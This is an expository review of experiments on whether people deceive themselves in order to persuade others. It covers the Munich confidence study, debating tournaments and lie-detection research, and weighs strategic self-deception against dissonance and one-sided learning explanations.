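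### Using a random ball to change confidence

A full test of Trivers's hypothesis must show both that a persuasion goal raises confidence and that confidence persuades. Employers gave higher ratings to contestants who were privately more confident, but those contestants may also have been better looking or better at the test. To isolate the effect of confidence, Schwardmann and van der Weele needed some contestants to be more confident than others purely by luck.

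They did this with noisy feedback. Before the interviews, the computer showed each contestant a ball from one of two virtual urns. The urn held 15 black balls and 5 red ones for contestants in the top two, and 5 black and 15 red for the rest. The contestants knew these rules, so a black ball was good news, but each had a one-in-four chance of seeing the misleading colour.

Consider Ana again, who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she finished in the top two. Bayes' rule gives the belief she should hold after seeing each colour:

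after a black ball: (0.6 × 0.75) / (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 82 per cent

after a red ball: (0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 0.15 / 0.45 ≈ 33 per cent

Ana has the same test score, face and manner in either case, but she goes into her interviews with a very different opinion of herself. The colour also reflects ability, because better performers see more black balls. The researchers therefore compared contestants with the same true status. Among those in the top two, for example, only luck determined who saw black and who saw red.

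Real contestants changed their beliefs less than Ana should. In the sessions used for the main test, a black ball raised belief by 17.6 points compared with a red one. Across the whole experiment, participants gave the feedback only about 60 per cent of the weight that Bayes' rule prescribes. Contestants gave good news no more weight than the control group did, so the persuasion goal made no detectable difference to how people used feedback they could not choose. The contestants had also taken the test before they heard about the prize, so they could not have gathered evidence selectively. Their extra confidence must have come from remembering or judging the same ten minutes more favourably.

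In each interview, a bell rang and the contestant said one sentence giving the probability that he or she was in the top two, using any number from 0 to 100. The employer had a few seconds to study the contestant's face and body language before the bell rang again. After four interviews, each employer estimated how likely each contestant was to be in the top two, and earned money for accuracy. The four estimates had to add up to 200, so their average was always 50.

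Contestants who had seen a black ball received ratings 5.65 points higher than equally able contestants who had seen a red one. Dividing this by the ball's effect on belief gives the effect of confidence:

5.65 / 17.6 ≈ 0.32

Each extra percentage point of private belief thus raised an employer's rating by about a third of a point. Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate because it uses something random (the ball) to vary something the experimenter cannot set directly (the belief). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.57, so the true effect could be much smaller or nearly twice as large.

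The calculation is valid only if the ball affected the ratings through confidence alone. This is fairly plausible because the scripted sentence kept contestants from mentioning the ball. But good news may also have put contestants in a good mood, and employers may have responded to their smiles.

The experiment shows that confidence helps people persuade, but the confidence it tested did not come from self-deception. A contestant who saw a misleading black ball had made an honest error. Someone who has talked herself into the same belief might be less convincing, particularly if she only half believes it, as the self-signalling model allows.

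### Words and manner

Trivers's argument depends on the speaker's manner, but confidence could also help persuade in a simpler way, by leading people to claim more. Most contestants told employers a higher figure than the one they privately believed, so whatever self-deception occurred did not replace lying. Contestants with more private confidence made higher claims, but those claims exceeded their private beliefs by less.

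Schwardmann and van der Weele's figures suggest that manner mattered more than words, although they judge that the two mattered about equally. An extra point of private belief raised the figure a contestant stated by 0.26 points, and each point on the stated figure went with a rating about 0.28 points higher, so the gain through words was only about 0.07 points. Among contestants who stated the same figure, an extra point of private belief still went with a rating about 0.29 points higher. This breakdown is less reliable than the overall effect of 0.32, because contestants chose what to say, and those who chose high figures may have differed in other ways.

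If sincerity works by removing cues to lying, it should matter most when employers know what to look for. In a third of the sessions, employers therefore took a three-minute tutorial on signs such as fidgeting, face-touching and fast breathing. But the randomisation failed, and only seven of the 48 contestants in these sessions saw a ball of the misleading colour, when about twelve should have. As a result, almost everyone who was confident after the feedback was also in the top two, which made it nearly impossible to tell whether employers were responding to confidence or to ability. Seven people are far too few to establish whether sincerity helps more against a skilled audience. Taken at face value, the results suggest that trained employers ignored confidence and recognised ability, which would count against the hypothesis.

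### What the extra confidence was worth

The prospect of the interviews raised contestants' belief by 4.2 points in the first experiment and 6.4 in the second, and each point of belief added 0.32 points to their rating. Multiplying the two effects gives an estimated gain from greater confidence of about 1.3 rating points in the first experiment and 2.0 in the second.

| Experiment | Rise in private belief | Gain in the employer's rating |
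|---|---|---|
| First (288 people) | 4.2 points | 4.2 × 0.32 ≈ 1.3 points |
| Follow-up (400 people) | 6.4 points | 6.4 × 0.32 ≈ 2.0 points |

On average, a contestant's rating would rise from 50 to 51 or 52. If each point of rating added one percentage point to the chance of winning €15, the extra confidence would be worth 20 to 30 cents. These figures are rough because both effects are uncertain and the second row applies the ball's effect from one experiment to the shift in belief from another.

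In the follow-up experiment, all the contestants had interviews, but half learned about them before stating their beliefs and half afterwards. Schwardmann and van der Weele expected those who knew early to do better. They found no evidence of this, and when they measured confidence again after the interviews, the gap between the groups had almost disappeared. In their view, the contestants who learned late became more confident as soon as they heard about the interviews. That would fit the hypothesis, but it would also mean that both groups went into the interviews equally confident, so comparing them could not show how much confidence helped. With 200 contestants, a gain of two rating points would have been hard to detect in any case.

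In terms of the previous section's formula, sincere belief had a small benefit and an even smaller cost. Contestants had to act on their inflated beliefs only in one bet, where an error of a few points cost a fraction of a cent. A founder who misjudges a battery has far more to lose. The experiment shows that beliefs respond to a modest reward when mistakes cost almost nothing, but not how they respond when mistakes are expensive. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who doubts the theory, told Scientific American that overconfidence may backfire in the long run. The experiment could not test this, because interviews lasted a few seconds and employers could not check anything or meet the contestants again.

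### Stopping while the evidence is good

Many persuaders know what they want to argue before they look at the evidence, and they can decide how much of it to look at. The founder who deceived herself about her battery stopped testing after one good result. Smith, Trivers and von Hippel studied this kind of selective search in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion* (2017), which Scientific American described as the first research to support Trivers's idea.

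The 306 online participants each wrote a speech about an invented man called Mark, with a bonus that depended on how well it persuaded people. Some had to make Mark seem likeable, some had to make him seem unlikeable, and the rest could convey whatever impression they formed. Participants learned about Mark from a series of short videos, which they could stop watching at any break. In one version, Mark began by recycling and returning a wallet, and later catcalled a woman and punched a friend. In the other, the bad behaviour came first.

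People who had to make Mark likeable stopped watching sooner when the good videos came first than when the bad ones did. They also formed a better opinion of him, and other participants rated their speeches as more convincing. The same thing happened in reverse among those who had to make him unlikeable. Smith and colleagues conclude that people convinced themselves through their biased search, which made them more persuasive.

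Stopping early need not involve self-deception. Someone who has to praise Mark and has just watched him return a wallet has enough material for a speech, and watching more takes time and may turn up nothing useful. The bias comes later, when the viewer treats these few flattering videos as a fair picture of Mark. A careful person would remember having stopped as soon as Mark looked good, and would hold a more tentative opinion of him than the videos alone would justify.

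The final step, from belief to persuasion, is the least secure. Smith and colleagues randomly assigned the goal and the order of the videos, but not the opinions that people formed. A writer who stopped after the good videos has different information from one who kept watching, as well as different beliefs. Her speech may be more convincing because she sincerely likes Mark, or because she has never seen him punch anyone and has only kind acts to describe. Similarly, a lawyer who reads only the helpful half of a file might write a more convincing brief without believing it. A design like the random ball avoids this problem because it changes a person's confidence without giving her anything new to say.

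### Choosing which answers to check

*Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2020) also examined how people choose information, this time about their own performance, as in the Munich study. About 600 Americans took an online general-knowledge test of 30 questions, with 15 seconds for each. They then did two tasks, and learned about the second only after finishing the first. One was to estimate their own score and rank, with bonuses for the most accurate estimates. The other was to write a short essay convincing reviewers that they had done well, with bonuses for the most successful essays. Half the participants wrote the essay first. The other half served as the comparison group, because they made their estimates before they knew they would have to persuade anyone.

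Before the first task, a third of the participants received no feedback on the test. Another third saw whether they had correctly answered ten questions that the researchers had selected to be representative. The remaining third could choose any ten questions to check.

On average, the persuaders had correctly answered 79.7 per cent of the questions they chose, compared with 67.4 per cent for the comparison group. When the researchers chose the questions, the figures were 80.0 and 77.9 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The persuaders evidently favoured questions they expected to have got right.

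The persuaders scored about 80 per cent both on the questions they chose to check and on the whole test, so the 12-point gap may not be simple self-flattery. Their sample was almost perfectly representative, while the comparison group checked questions on which they had done worse than on the test as a whole. This is sensible for someone who wants an accurate estimate, because checking an answer one is already sure of teaches very little.

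Soldà and colleagues then repeated the version with self-chosen questions in a laboratory with 100 Australian students. The persuaders had correctly answered 75 per cent of the questions they chose to check, 12 percentage points more than their score on the whole test, while the comparison group again checked slightly harder questions than average. In both studies, a persuasion goal changed what people looked up, but persuaders collected an overly favourable sample only in the laboratory.

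Even a persuader who selects favourable evidence may not be deceiving herself. She may check ten easy questions so that she can tell reviewers in her essay that she got nine right, rather than to reassure herself. To know whether she deceived herself, we need to know what she believed afterwards.

### Small shifts and null results

Across the whole online study, persuaders estimated their score at 23.2 out of 31 and the comparison group at 22.5, though the two groups had done about equally well. Persuaders also thought they had beaten 72.9 per cent of the other participants, while the comparison group thought they had beaten 69.8 per cent. The difference in perceived rank is a *d* of roughly 0.16, somewhat smaller than in Munich.

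Both groups underestimated their scores, the comparison group by 1.4 questions and the persuaders by 0.6, so having to persuade made people more accurate on this measure. Both groups also greatly overrated their rank, the persuaders more so. Moore and Healy describe this combination of underestimated scores and overrated ranks for easy tests. A shift towards a persuasion goal should not automatically count as a false belief, because a group that starts out too pessimistic can become more accurate as it moves towards that goal.

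Soldà and colleagues had predicted that the shift would grow as people gained more freedom to choose their feedback. The table gives the persuaders' average minus the comparison group's in each version of the online study.

| Feedback | Estimated score | Estimated score, allowing for actual score | Estimated percentage of people beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.35 | +0.61 | +2.3 |
| Ten questions picked by the researchers | +0.99 | +0.67 | +3.5 |
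| Ten questions picked by the participant | +1.32 | +1.18 | +3.4 |

Participants' estimates of their scores shifted most when they chose their own feedback, as predicted, and the figure of +1.18 is the only statistically significant one in the table. But the differences between the rows were not significant, and estimates of rank shifted about as much when the researchers picked the questions. When the researchers adjusted for participants' actual rank, the largest shift was among those who received no feedback. The working paper reports "no clear evidence" for the prediction. Soldà is less cautious in an article for general readers, claiming that people's self-deception depends on how much room the situation leaves them. The study shows that people use such room when they have it, but not that they become more confident as a result.

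The laboratory results were also mixed. Persuaders estimated their scores 1.7 questions higher than the comparison group did, and their ranks nearly 7 points higher, but with only 50 people in each group, neither difference was significant. After adjusting for the persuaders' slightly worse performance on the test, the gap in estimated scores grew to 2.8 questions and was clearly significant, but the gap in estimated ranks was still not significant.

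### From biased feedback to better essays

Soldà and colleagues also wanted to show that the persuaders' choice of feedback had made them more confident, and that this confidence had made their essays more persuasive. They used the same statistical method as Schwardmann and van der Weele, but with the random order of the two tasks instead of the ball.

The first link requires the persuasion goal to affect beliefs only through the feedback that people chose. The Munich experiment gives good reason to doubt this, because its contestants became more confident as soon as they heard about the prize, before they had any feedback. If the same happened here, the method would attribute to the chosen questions a change in belief that would have occurred without them.

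The estimate of the second link is valid only if the order of the tasks affected the essays solely through the writers' beliefs. Among writers who chose their own feedback, the combined online and laboratory data suggest that each additional question a writer believed they had answered correctly raised the reviewers' guesses by about 0.6 of a question. The effect is statistically significant in the combined data and in the laboratory study, but not in the online study.

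But the order of the tasks affected several things besides belief. The comparison group wrote their essays after committing to an honest estimate of their score, and some may have felt bound to repeat it. They also wrote later in the session, when they were perhaps more tired. The persuaders had better feedback to quote. Any of these differences could have raised the reviewers' guesses even if private belief had no effect on persuasion. By contrast, the ball in Munich changed only a contestant's belief and perhaps her mood.

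The more direct comparisons are not very encouraging either. In the online study as a whole, reviewers' guesses of the persuaders' scores were about half a question higher than their guesses for the comparison group. This difference was significant, but not after allowing for actual scores. Reviewers rated the two groups' essays almost equally convincing, with averages of 3.16 and 3.13. In the laboratory, the guesses were about one question higher for the persuaders, but this difference was not significant.

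Soldà and colleagues acknowledge in the working paper that their assumptions are restrictive, but they still wrote in its abstract that the extra confidence had a positive effect on persuasiveness. In the published abstract, they call the evidence for this effect "suggestive", which is as much as the method can support. The random ball in Munich is therefore the best evidence in these studies that private confidence persuades.

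### Measuring belief before or after the argument

On Trivers's account, the belief has to come before the persuasion, because a belief formed after a pitch can't have made that pitch more convincing. It therefore matters when researchers ask people what they believe.

Schwardmann and van der Weele asked about beliefs when the contestants knew that interviews were coming but had not yet spoken to an employer or received full instructions for the interviews. Some may have rehearsed in their heads, but the act of arguing cannot explain the shift in their reported beliefs. The result is therefore the clearest evidence that expecting to persuade someone can, by itself, change what people report believing.

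In the study by Soldà and colleagues, the persuaders estimated their performance after writing the essay. Someone who has just spent several minutes listing reasons why she did well will recall them easily, which could raise her estimate even if she had felt no need to convince herself beforehand. The persuaders' choice of feedback is better evidence of anticipation, because they picked their questions before they started writing. Participants in the Mark study also stopped watching before they wrote their speeches, so writing cannot have caused their selective viewing. Their opinions of Mark fit Trivers's sequence only if they had also formed them before writing.

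Arguing may well change beliefs on its own. In real debating competitions, people who had to argue for a randomly assigned motion came to think better of it, according to the summary in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)* (Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues, 2024).

This possibility also complicates the follow-up in Munich, where contestants who learned about the interviews late were as confident as the others by the time the interviews ended. Schwardmann and van der Weele think these contestants became more confident when they heard about the interviews. But by the end they had also told four employers how well they had done, usually with some exaggeration, and they may have started to believe it. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to ask the late group for their beliefs again just before the first interview.

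## Whether arguing a side amounts to self-deception

People whose views shift towards the side they have to argue may be deceiving themselves, but collecting reasons for one view might shift anyone's opinion in the same way. Debating tournaments are a good place to study this shift because experienced debaters regularly defend positions they did not choose. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two in person and two online.

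### Fifteen minutes to prepare

In each round, the organisers announce a motion, such as one regretting that the EU introduced freedom of movement. A random draw puts two teams of two on each side, and they have 15 minutes to prepare without looking anything up. Debaters know the draw is random, so they cannot take their side as a hint about which view is right. In some other experiments, participants might suspect the researcher gave them a position because it is sound.

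Just before their speeches, the debaters estimated how likely certain factual statements were to be true. For the motion on free movement, one statement was that more than 35 per cent of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. Debaters arguing against free movement would want this to be true. The debaters also estimated the chance that the side supporting the motion would win most of the other debates on it. Their own debate was excluded, so confidence in their own speaking gave them no reason to raise this estimate. Accurate estimates improved their chances of winning a cash prize. Finally, they divided a sum of up to €10 between a neutral charity and one whose cause fitted one side of the motion.

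Before the debaters knew the motions, the two sides had the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, their average beliefs differed by 7.2 percentage points, with each side leaning towards the facts that suited its position.

| Measure | Gap between sides before the debate | Gap after the debate | Size of the first gap (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in convenient facts | 7.2 points | 5.1 points | 0.26 |
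| Confidence in the side's case | 5.9 points | 7.9 points (online only) | 0.23 |
| Donations, on a nine-step scale | 0.1 steps | 0.2 steps | 0.05 |

The gap in donations before the debate was not statistically significant. Debaters at the two in-person tournaments did favour the charity that suited their side, and the 2019 version of *Self-Persuasion*, which covered only those tournaments, reported this as a finding. Online debaters showed no such preference before the debate. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that the online debaters rushed the question, which was the last and most complicated one. The evidence that debaters change their beliefs is therefore much better than the evidence that they change what they care about.

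On average, these effects were about 21 per cent as large as those in seven earlier laboratory studies. Without the donations, the figure would be about 28 per cent. The researchers suggest that journals may favour large effects and that laboratory researchers may choose topics on which people are easily swayed. Topic did matter in the debates, where the gap in factual belief was more than three times the average on a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism.

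The gaps in the table are also larger than the distance each debater moved, because the two sides moved in opposite directions. Adjudicators, who had no side to argue, answered somewhere between the two sides. Each side therefore moved by roughly half the gap, or 3.6 points on factual questions, which is a *d* of about 0.13. The Munich contestants, whom Schwardmann and van der Weele compared with people who had nothing to argue, moved more than twice as far as measured by *d*.

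Neither the gap in factual beliefs nor the gap in confidence between the two sides changed significantly after an hour of debate, though the study could have missed a modest change. The debaters did learn new arguments. At the online tournaments, the average debater could name 2.8 arguments for the opposing side before the debate and 3.5 after it. Their political disagreements also shrank. Before the debate, those whose politics fitted a motion put 4.6 points more probability on the facts that supported it, and afterwards only 1.4 points more. This may be because many debaters had to argue against their own politics, while none had to argue against their assigned side.

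Debaters with more than the median number of years in debating had a gap in factual belief of about 4 points, compared with 10 among the rest, but their gap in confidence was no smaller. Experience was not randomly assigned, so the factual gap may be smaller because experienced debaters know more facts. The adjudicators, who know competitive debating well, predicted the gap in confidence almost exactly and somewhat overestimated the gap in factual belief, so people in the debating world evidently show the bias despite knowing about it.

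### What a biased answer costs

At the online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues randomly varied the prize for accurate answers between €5 and €50. If debaters knew the truth and were shading their answers, more money should have made them more honest. Their chance of winning the prize followed this rule:

chance of winning = 1 − (outcome − stated probability)²

A debater's chance of winning the prize is 1 minus the squared difference between the probability she states and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose she thinks the statement has a 60 per cent chance of being true. If she says so, her chance of winning, by her own estimate, is 76 per cent. If she says 70 per cent, it is 75 per cent. Misstating her belief lowers her chance by the square of the misstatement, here 0.1² = 0.01.

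As in Munich, small misstatements cost very little, even when the prize is large. Moving an answer by 3.6 points lowers the chance of winning by 0.036², or about 0.13 percentage points, which is worth less than a cent with a €5 prize and between six and seven cents with a €50 prize. The researchers put the cost higher, at 19 cents and €2, by comparing adjudicators, who had a 69 per cent chance of winning, with debaters, who had only about 65 or 66. But that comparison counts everything that made adjudicators more accurate, including whatever else they knew. It also reflects some debaters moving much further than the average.

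The gap in factual belief was 8.1 points with the larger prize and 7.5 with the smaller one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to 5.0 with the larger prize, but that difference was not statistically significant. These estimates are too imprecise to show that money makes no difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the factual belief gap runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of nearly 7.

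The timing of the offer limits the test further. Debaters saw which prize applied when they read each question, after they had finished preparing. A larger prize could have stopped them from exaggerating or made them think again, but it couldn't have changed how they spent the 15 minutes of preparation. The result somewhat supports the view that they believed their answers, but it doesn't show what would happen if people knew from the start that a mistake would be expensive.

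### Strategy, dissonance or one-sided arguments

According to the strategic self-deception hypothesis, the debaters' beliefs shift toward their side because believing their case will help them win. Schwardmann and colleagues found some evidence of such a benefit. Debaters whose factual beliefs already suited their side before they knew the motion later received slightly higher scores from the adjudicators, though the result fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even a firm result would not show that the shift is strategic, because a belief can help a debater without having arisen for that reason. The researchers say they cannot tell from their experiment whether the shift is strategic or a by-product of arguing.

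According to cognitive dissonance theory, people may also change a belief to ease the discomfort they feel when it conflicts with what they do. In a 1959 experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith, people did a boring task and then told someone else that it was enjoyable. Those paid $1 to say so later rated the task 1.8 points higher than an unpaid comparison group did, on a scale from −5 to 5. Those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. According to the theory, $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while people who had lied for $1 felt better if they decided that the task had been fun after all.

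This theory also predicts that people who freely agree to argue against their own view will change their minds more than people who are told to, because the instruction gives them an excuse. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis and Sleegers, 2024, *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*) tested this with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Some students wrote an essay in favour of higher tuition fees after the researchers had stressed that it was their choice, some wrote it with little choice, and others wrote about a neutral topic. Choice made no significant difference to their attitudes, but students who wrote against their own view ended up with different attitudes from those who wrote the neutral essay.

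In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers says that this last result still tends to support the theory's core hypothesis. That seems generous, because a student who has just thought of several reasons for higher fees might change her mind without any discomfort. The debates also cast doubt on discomfort as the explanation. A public draw assigned each debater her side, which gave her a perfect excuse for what she would say, and she reported her beliefs before she had said any of it. If discomfort explains her shift, she must have felt it before speaking and despite that excuse.

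The remaining explanation is plain learning. A debater who has spent 15 minutes thinking of reasons for one side has more of those reasons in mind and judges the question by them. This can happen even if she doesn't want the conclusion to be true, as long as she forgets, or fails to allow for, the fact that she looked for arguments on only one side. Researchers call this selection neglect, which means treating a lopsided sample as a representative one.

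The debaters did collect a lopsided sample of arguments, with almost one more on average for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 44 per cent of the shift in confidence, but only 14 per cent of the shift in factual belief. The 14 per cent looks like a problem for the learning explanation, though it may be low partly because counting arguments is a crude measure. A debater who builds her whole case on the claim that the British public dislikes free movement may come to believe the survey statement without having many more arguments on her side. The study also didn't assign the number of arguments at random, so people who were already moving towards their side may have found more arguments for it.

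Whether the shift is self-deception depends on which explanation is right. If debaters change their beliefs in order to persuade or to feel better, the belief is motivated, and it counts as self-deception when it is false and goes against their evidence. If they have only given their own arguments too much weight, they are biased, but not because they wanted to believe their side. In all three cases some debaters misjudge the facts, because a random draw cannot make a survey result more likely to be true.

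### Persuading and summarising

A direct way to separate the effect of wanting to persuade from that of learning one side's arguments is to give people the same material with and without a reason to persuade. Yunhao Zhang and David Rand did this in *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception* (2025). They paid some participants to write messages persuading others to support or oppose a social issue, and paid the rest to summarise arguments for or against it. They then compared how much each task changed participants' beliefs and actions.

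Persuaders and summarisers both spend time on one side's arguments, but only the persuaders gain from making someone else agree. If the persuaders change their beliefs more, the difference roughly measures what the persuasion goal adds. If the summarisers change theirs just as much, one-sided arguments are enough to explain the effect. *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People* (Zhang and Rand, 2024) described the study and invited forecasts of its results. It called the self-deception account popular but "empirically untested". The title of the published paper states the conclusion Zhang and Rand drew from the experiment.

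By that conclusion, evidence of self-persuasion isn't enough to show self-deception, which is a fair criticism of much of the work on paid persuasion, but persuaders may still deceive themselves. The experiment also used written messages, and by Trivers's argument, people have little reason to deceive themselves in writing, where nobody can hear a voice falter. A defender of the hypothesis could accept that summarising and persuading have the same effect in writing and still expect a difference face to face.

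### Beliefs that shift before anyone argues

The Munich contestants became more confident before they had spoken to any employers. If people learn from the arguments they produce, their beliefs should not change until they have produced some.

Other experiments also show that a role can bias people very early. *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2020) reports ten experiments, with 3,104 participants in total, in which an incentive to advocate was enough to change people's beliefs about someone's character or guilt, or about the right punishment. The effect appeared even when people could earn money for true beliefs, and even among professional lawyers, whose training is supposed to prevent it.

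Bias can also arise while people read. In a mock trial that Linda Babcock and colleagues ran in 1995, pairs of opponents read the same case file and then said what settlement they considered fair. The figures given by opponents who knew their roles before reading were about $26,000 further apart than those given by opponents who did not. A later replication by other researchers found effects about half as large on average. Since everyone had the same file, the difference must come from how people read it. The founder with the damning test report is in a similar position if she knows before opening it that she has investors to convince.

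So learning from one's own finished arguments cannot be the whole explanation, but a broader version that includes arguments people make in their heads could still work. A contestant who expects to tell an employer that she did well may start recalling the puzzles she solved, and then judge her performance by those. The economist John Conlon has shown that this kind of rehearsal strongly affects memory. He had people talk about some of their classes and not others, and a week later they recalled 72 per cent of the classes they had talked about but only 46 per cent of the rest. He also randomly assigned them to talk about either successes or failures. Successes made up 63 per cent of the classes remembered by people who had talked about successes, and 42 per cent of those remembered by people who had talked about failures. Since Conlon chose the topic, this difference could arise without anyone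 wanting a flattering memory.

This broader version is harder to refute and harder to tell apart from motivated reasoning. Nobody told the Munich contestants to think about their successes. Their stated beliefs would look the same whether they did so because they hoped they had done well or only to have something to say. In the first case, a wish shaped what they remembered, which is motivated reasoning by definition. The second is closer to plain learning.

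Telling people to be neutral does not seem to help either. Spamann (2020), in *Extension*, randomly assigned law students to represent one side of a legal argument in class. Within 40 minutes, their predictions favoured that side, and reminding them that prediction calls for a more neutral view than advocacy made no difference. This does not show that the students wanted to believe their own side. A student who had merely forgotten that her reasons were one-sided might be expected to correct for it when reminded, but she may not know how large a correction to make.

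### Mercier's objection

Hugo Mercier thinks "self-deception" is the wrong name for most of this. He and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning developed largely to produce arguments that persuade other people. Someone good at finding reasons for her own side will tend to convince herself too, but on this view her conviction is a side effect. In a blog post comparing the two theories, Schwardmann and van der Weele connect the debating experiments with Mercier and Sperber's account, and the Munich experiment with Trivers's.

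In *Self-deception: Adaptation or by-product?* (2011), a commentary on von Hippel and Trivers, Mercier traces the biases they discuss to several ordinary causes. People like to think well of themselves, they reason in favour of conclusions they already hold, and they have no access to much of what goes on in their own minds. None of these requires a mechanism for hiding the truth from oneself. He adds that such a mechanism could do harm, because people with distorted beliefs may fail to get their message across, and because lies can damage relationships more when the liar has come to believe them.

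Mercier's criticism is persuasive about the purpose of the bias. None of the experiments above shows that people changed their beliefs because it would make them more convincing, and most would have produced much the same results if the bias were a by-product. The criticism is weaker as an objection to the term "self-deception". Deflationists do not require a mechanism designed for self-deception, so a founder who stops testing her battery because she wants it to be safe can deceive herself even if evolution never favoured self-deception in founders.

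The debaters are a less clear case. They wanted to win, and probably didn't care what British people had told a survey about the Schengen area. Wanting to win led them to look for convenient arguments, which may have led them to the belief. Whether this counts as self-deception depends on whether self-deceivers must want the belief itself. If any motive that biases the search for arguments is enough, most advocates regularly deceive themselves. "Self-persuasion" is a safer term for what the debating experiments measured.

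### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one feature of the task at a time and seeing how far beliefs move.

| Change to the task | If people shift in order to persuade | If people shift to reduce dissonance | If people learn from one-sided arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| They summarise one side instead of persuading | Smaller shift | Probably a smaller shift | About the same shift |
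| Persuasion pays more | Larger shift | Smaller shift | No change, unless they prepare harder |
| They choose freely whether to argue | No change | Larger shift | No change |
| The audience can see and hear them | Larger shift | No clear prediction | No change |
| They must prepare both sides equally | Some shift remains | Some shift remains | Little or no shift |

The large replication tested free choice, and its result went against the dissonance account. Zhang and Rand tested summarising. The tenfold prize in the debates rewarded accuracy, so it doesn't show whether people believe what they profit from believing. To test this, researchers would have to raise the prize for winning without changing the prize for accuracy. They would also have to count how many arguments people think of, since a bigger prize may just make them work harder.

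The audience matters most for Trivers's hypothesis, because only his explanation depends on the audience noticing cues to lying. Researchers could tell some persuaders that they will meet their audience in person and others that they will send a typed message, then measure their private beliefs before they start to prepare. A comparison group could be given the same two conditions but asked only to deliver a neutral summary. If expecting to meet the audience shifted the persuaders' beliefs but not the summarisers', dissonance and one-sided learning would not easily explain the result.

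## Whether a sincere believer persuades better than a liar

The strategic self-deception hypothesis requires sincere people to be more convincing than liars. Lie-detection experiments give a rough estimate of this advantage, because they record how often listeners believe truth-tellers and how often they believe liars.

### How often people catch a lie

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths without training or special aids. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies.

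Listeners believed 61 per cent of truths and 53 per cent of lies, which gave truthful speakers an advantage of eight percentage points. Two later experiments found smaller advantages (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025, *Why Don't People Lie More?*; Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015, *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive*).

| Source | Truths believed | Lies believed | Advantage of truth |
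|---|---|---|---|
| Bond and DePaulo | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| Gneezy and Serra-Garcia | 56% | 52% | 4 points |
| Wright and colleagues | 54% | 51% | 3 points |

The earlier founder example assumed a ten-point advantage, which now looks a little generous. Even the figures in the table may be too high for a self-deceiver, because truthful speakers are sincere and often have real events to describe, whereas a self-deceiver is sincere about something false.

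In an experiment by Wright and colleagues, lying was a strain, as Trivers's argument assumes, but the strain did little to help listeners detect lies. Seventy-five adults, in groups of five, took turns stating an opinion on subjects such as animal testing. A tablet showed each speaker whether to give a real opinion or a false one, and the other four judged which it was, with £50 prizes for the best performers. Liars took 5.5 seconds to start speaking, compared with 4.1 for people telling the truth, and spoke for 17 seconds instead of 22. They also reported more guilt, anxiety and mental effort. Yet the listeners were right only 51.5 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

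In the meta-analysis *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) conclude that lie detection fails mainly because liars and honest people behave only slightly differently, and that people rarely look for the wrong signs. This supports the commentators who doubted that self-deceivers gain much by not showing the signs of lying. Sincerity may not remove all the signs either. Bond and DePaulo found that people look deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, so a founder who desperately needs the money might seem shifty even if she believes every word.

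### Whether laboratories understate the ability

Von Hippel and Trivers think people catch more lies in everyday life than in laboratories. Vrij (2011), in *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive*, objects that they offer no evidence that people are good lie detectors and give unconvincing reasons for setting aside the evidence to the contrary.

Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) later argued in more detail, in *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?*, that people register lies in bodily and other unconscious reactions but often fail to act on them because accusing someone of lying is socially risky. If so, accuracy should improve when the stakes are high or when an accusation carries little social risk, and investors might turn down a liar because of an unease they could not explain. But a commentary on their article, also titled *Can ordinary people detect deception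 after all?* (2017), objects that the article's claims do not match the studies it cites and that it gives no testable definition of an unconscious process.

The idea that questioning helps has better support. Levine and Blair (2018), in *Accurate expert deception detection*, defend experiments in which expert interrogators caught liars with exceptionally high accuracy. They say this is possible when the questioner can compare the speaker's statements with the context and press for an honest confession, as often happens outside the laboratory.

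Sincerity helps a founder when an investor presses her to admit a problem, because she does not believe there is one. It does not protect her if the investor checks the facts. It should therefore be most useful against a skilled questioner who has no other way to learn the truth, a situation that the usual experiments do not test.

### What people expect of truths and lies

People overestimate how much telling the truth helps a speaker to be believed. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia described three conversations to 1,011 Americans and asked whether the listener would believe the speaker. In one, a car seller tells a buyer that no dog has travelled in the car. Participants thought the buyer would believe this 46 per cent of the time if it was true and 27 per cent if it was false, though the seller's words were the same. When a guest praised a friend's cooking, the figures were 98 and 71 per cent.

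To test such expectations, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia had 100 students in San Diego each record two 30-second videos. In one, students described the news after seeing a headline and picture from the *New York Times*, and in the other, they saw a blank screen and had to make a story up. They could earn $10 for convincing a viewer that a video described real news. They also predicted how many of ten viewers would believe each video. Then 193 people online each watched 20 of the videos and could earn $5 for judging correctly.

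The students expected viewers to believe their true videos 67 per cent of the time and their false ones 51 per cent. The actual figures were 56 and 52 per cent, so on average they overestimated how often the truth would be believed but were nearly right about their lies. However, students who expected their made-up story to be especially convincing did no better with it than the others.

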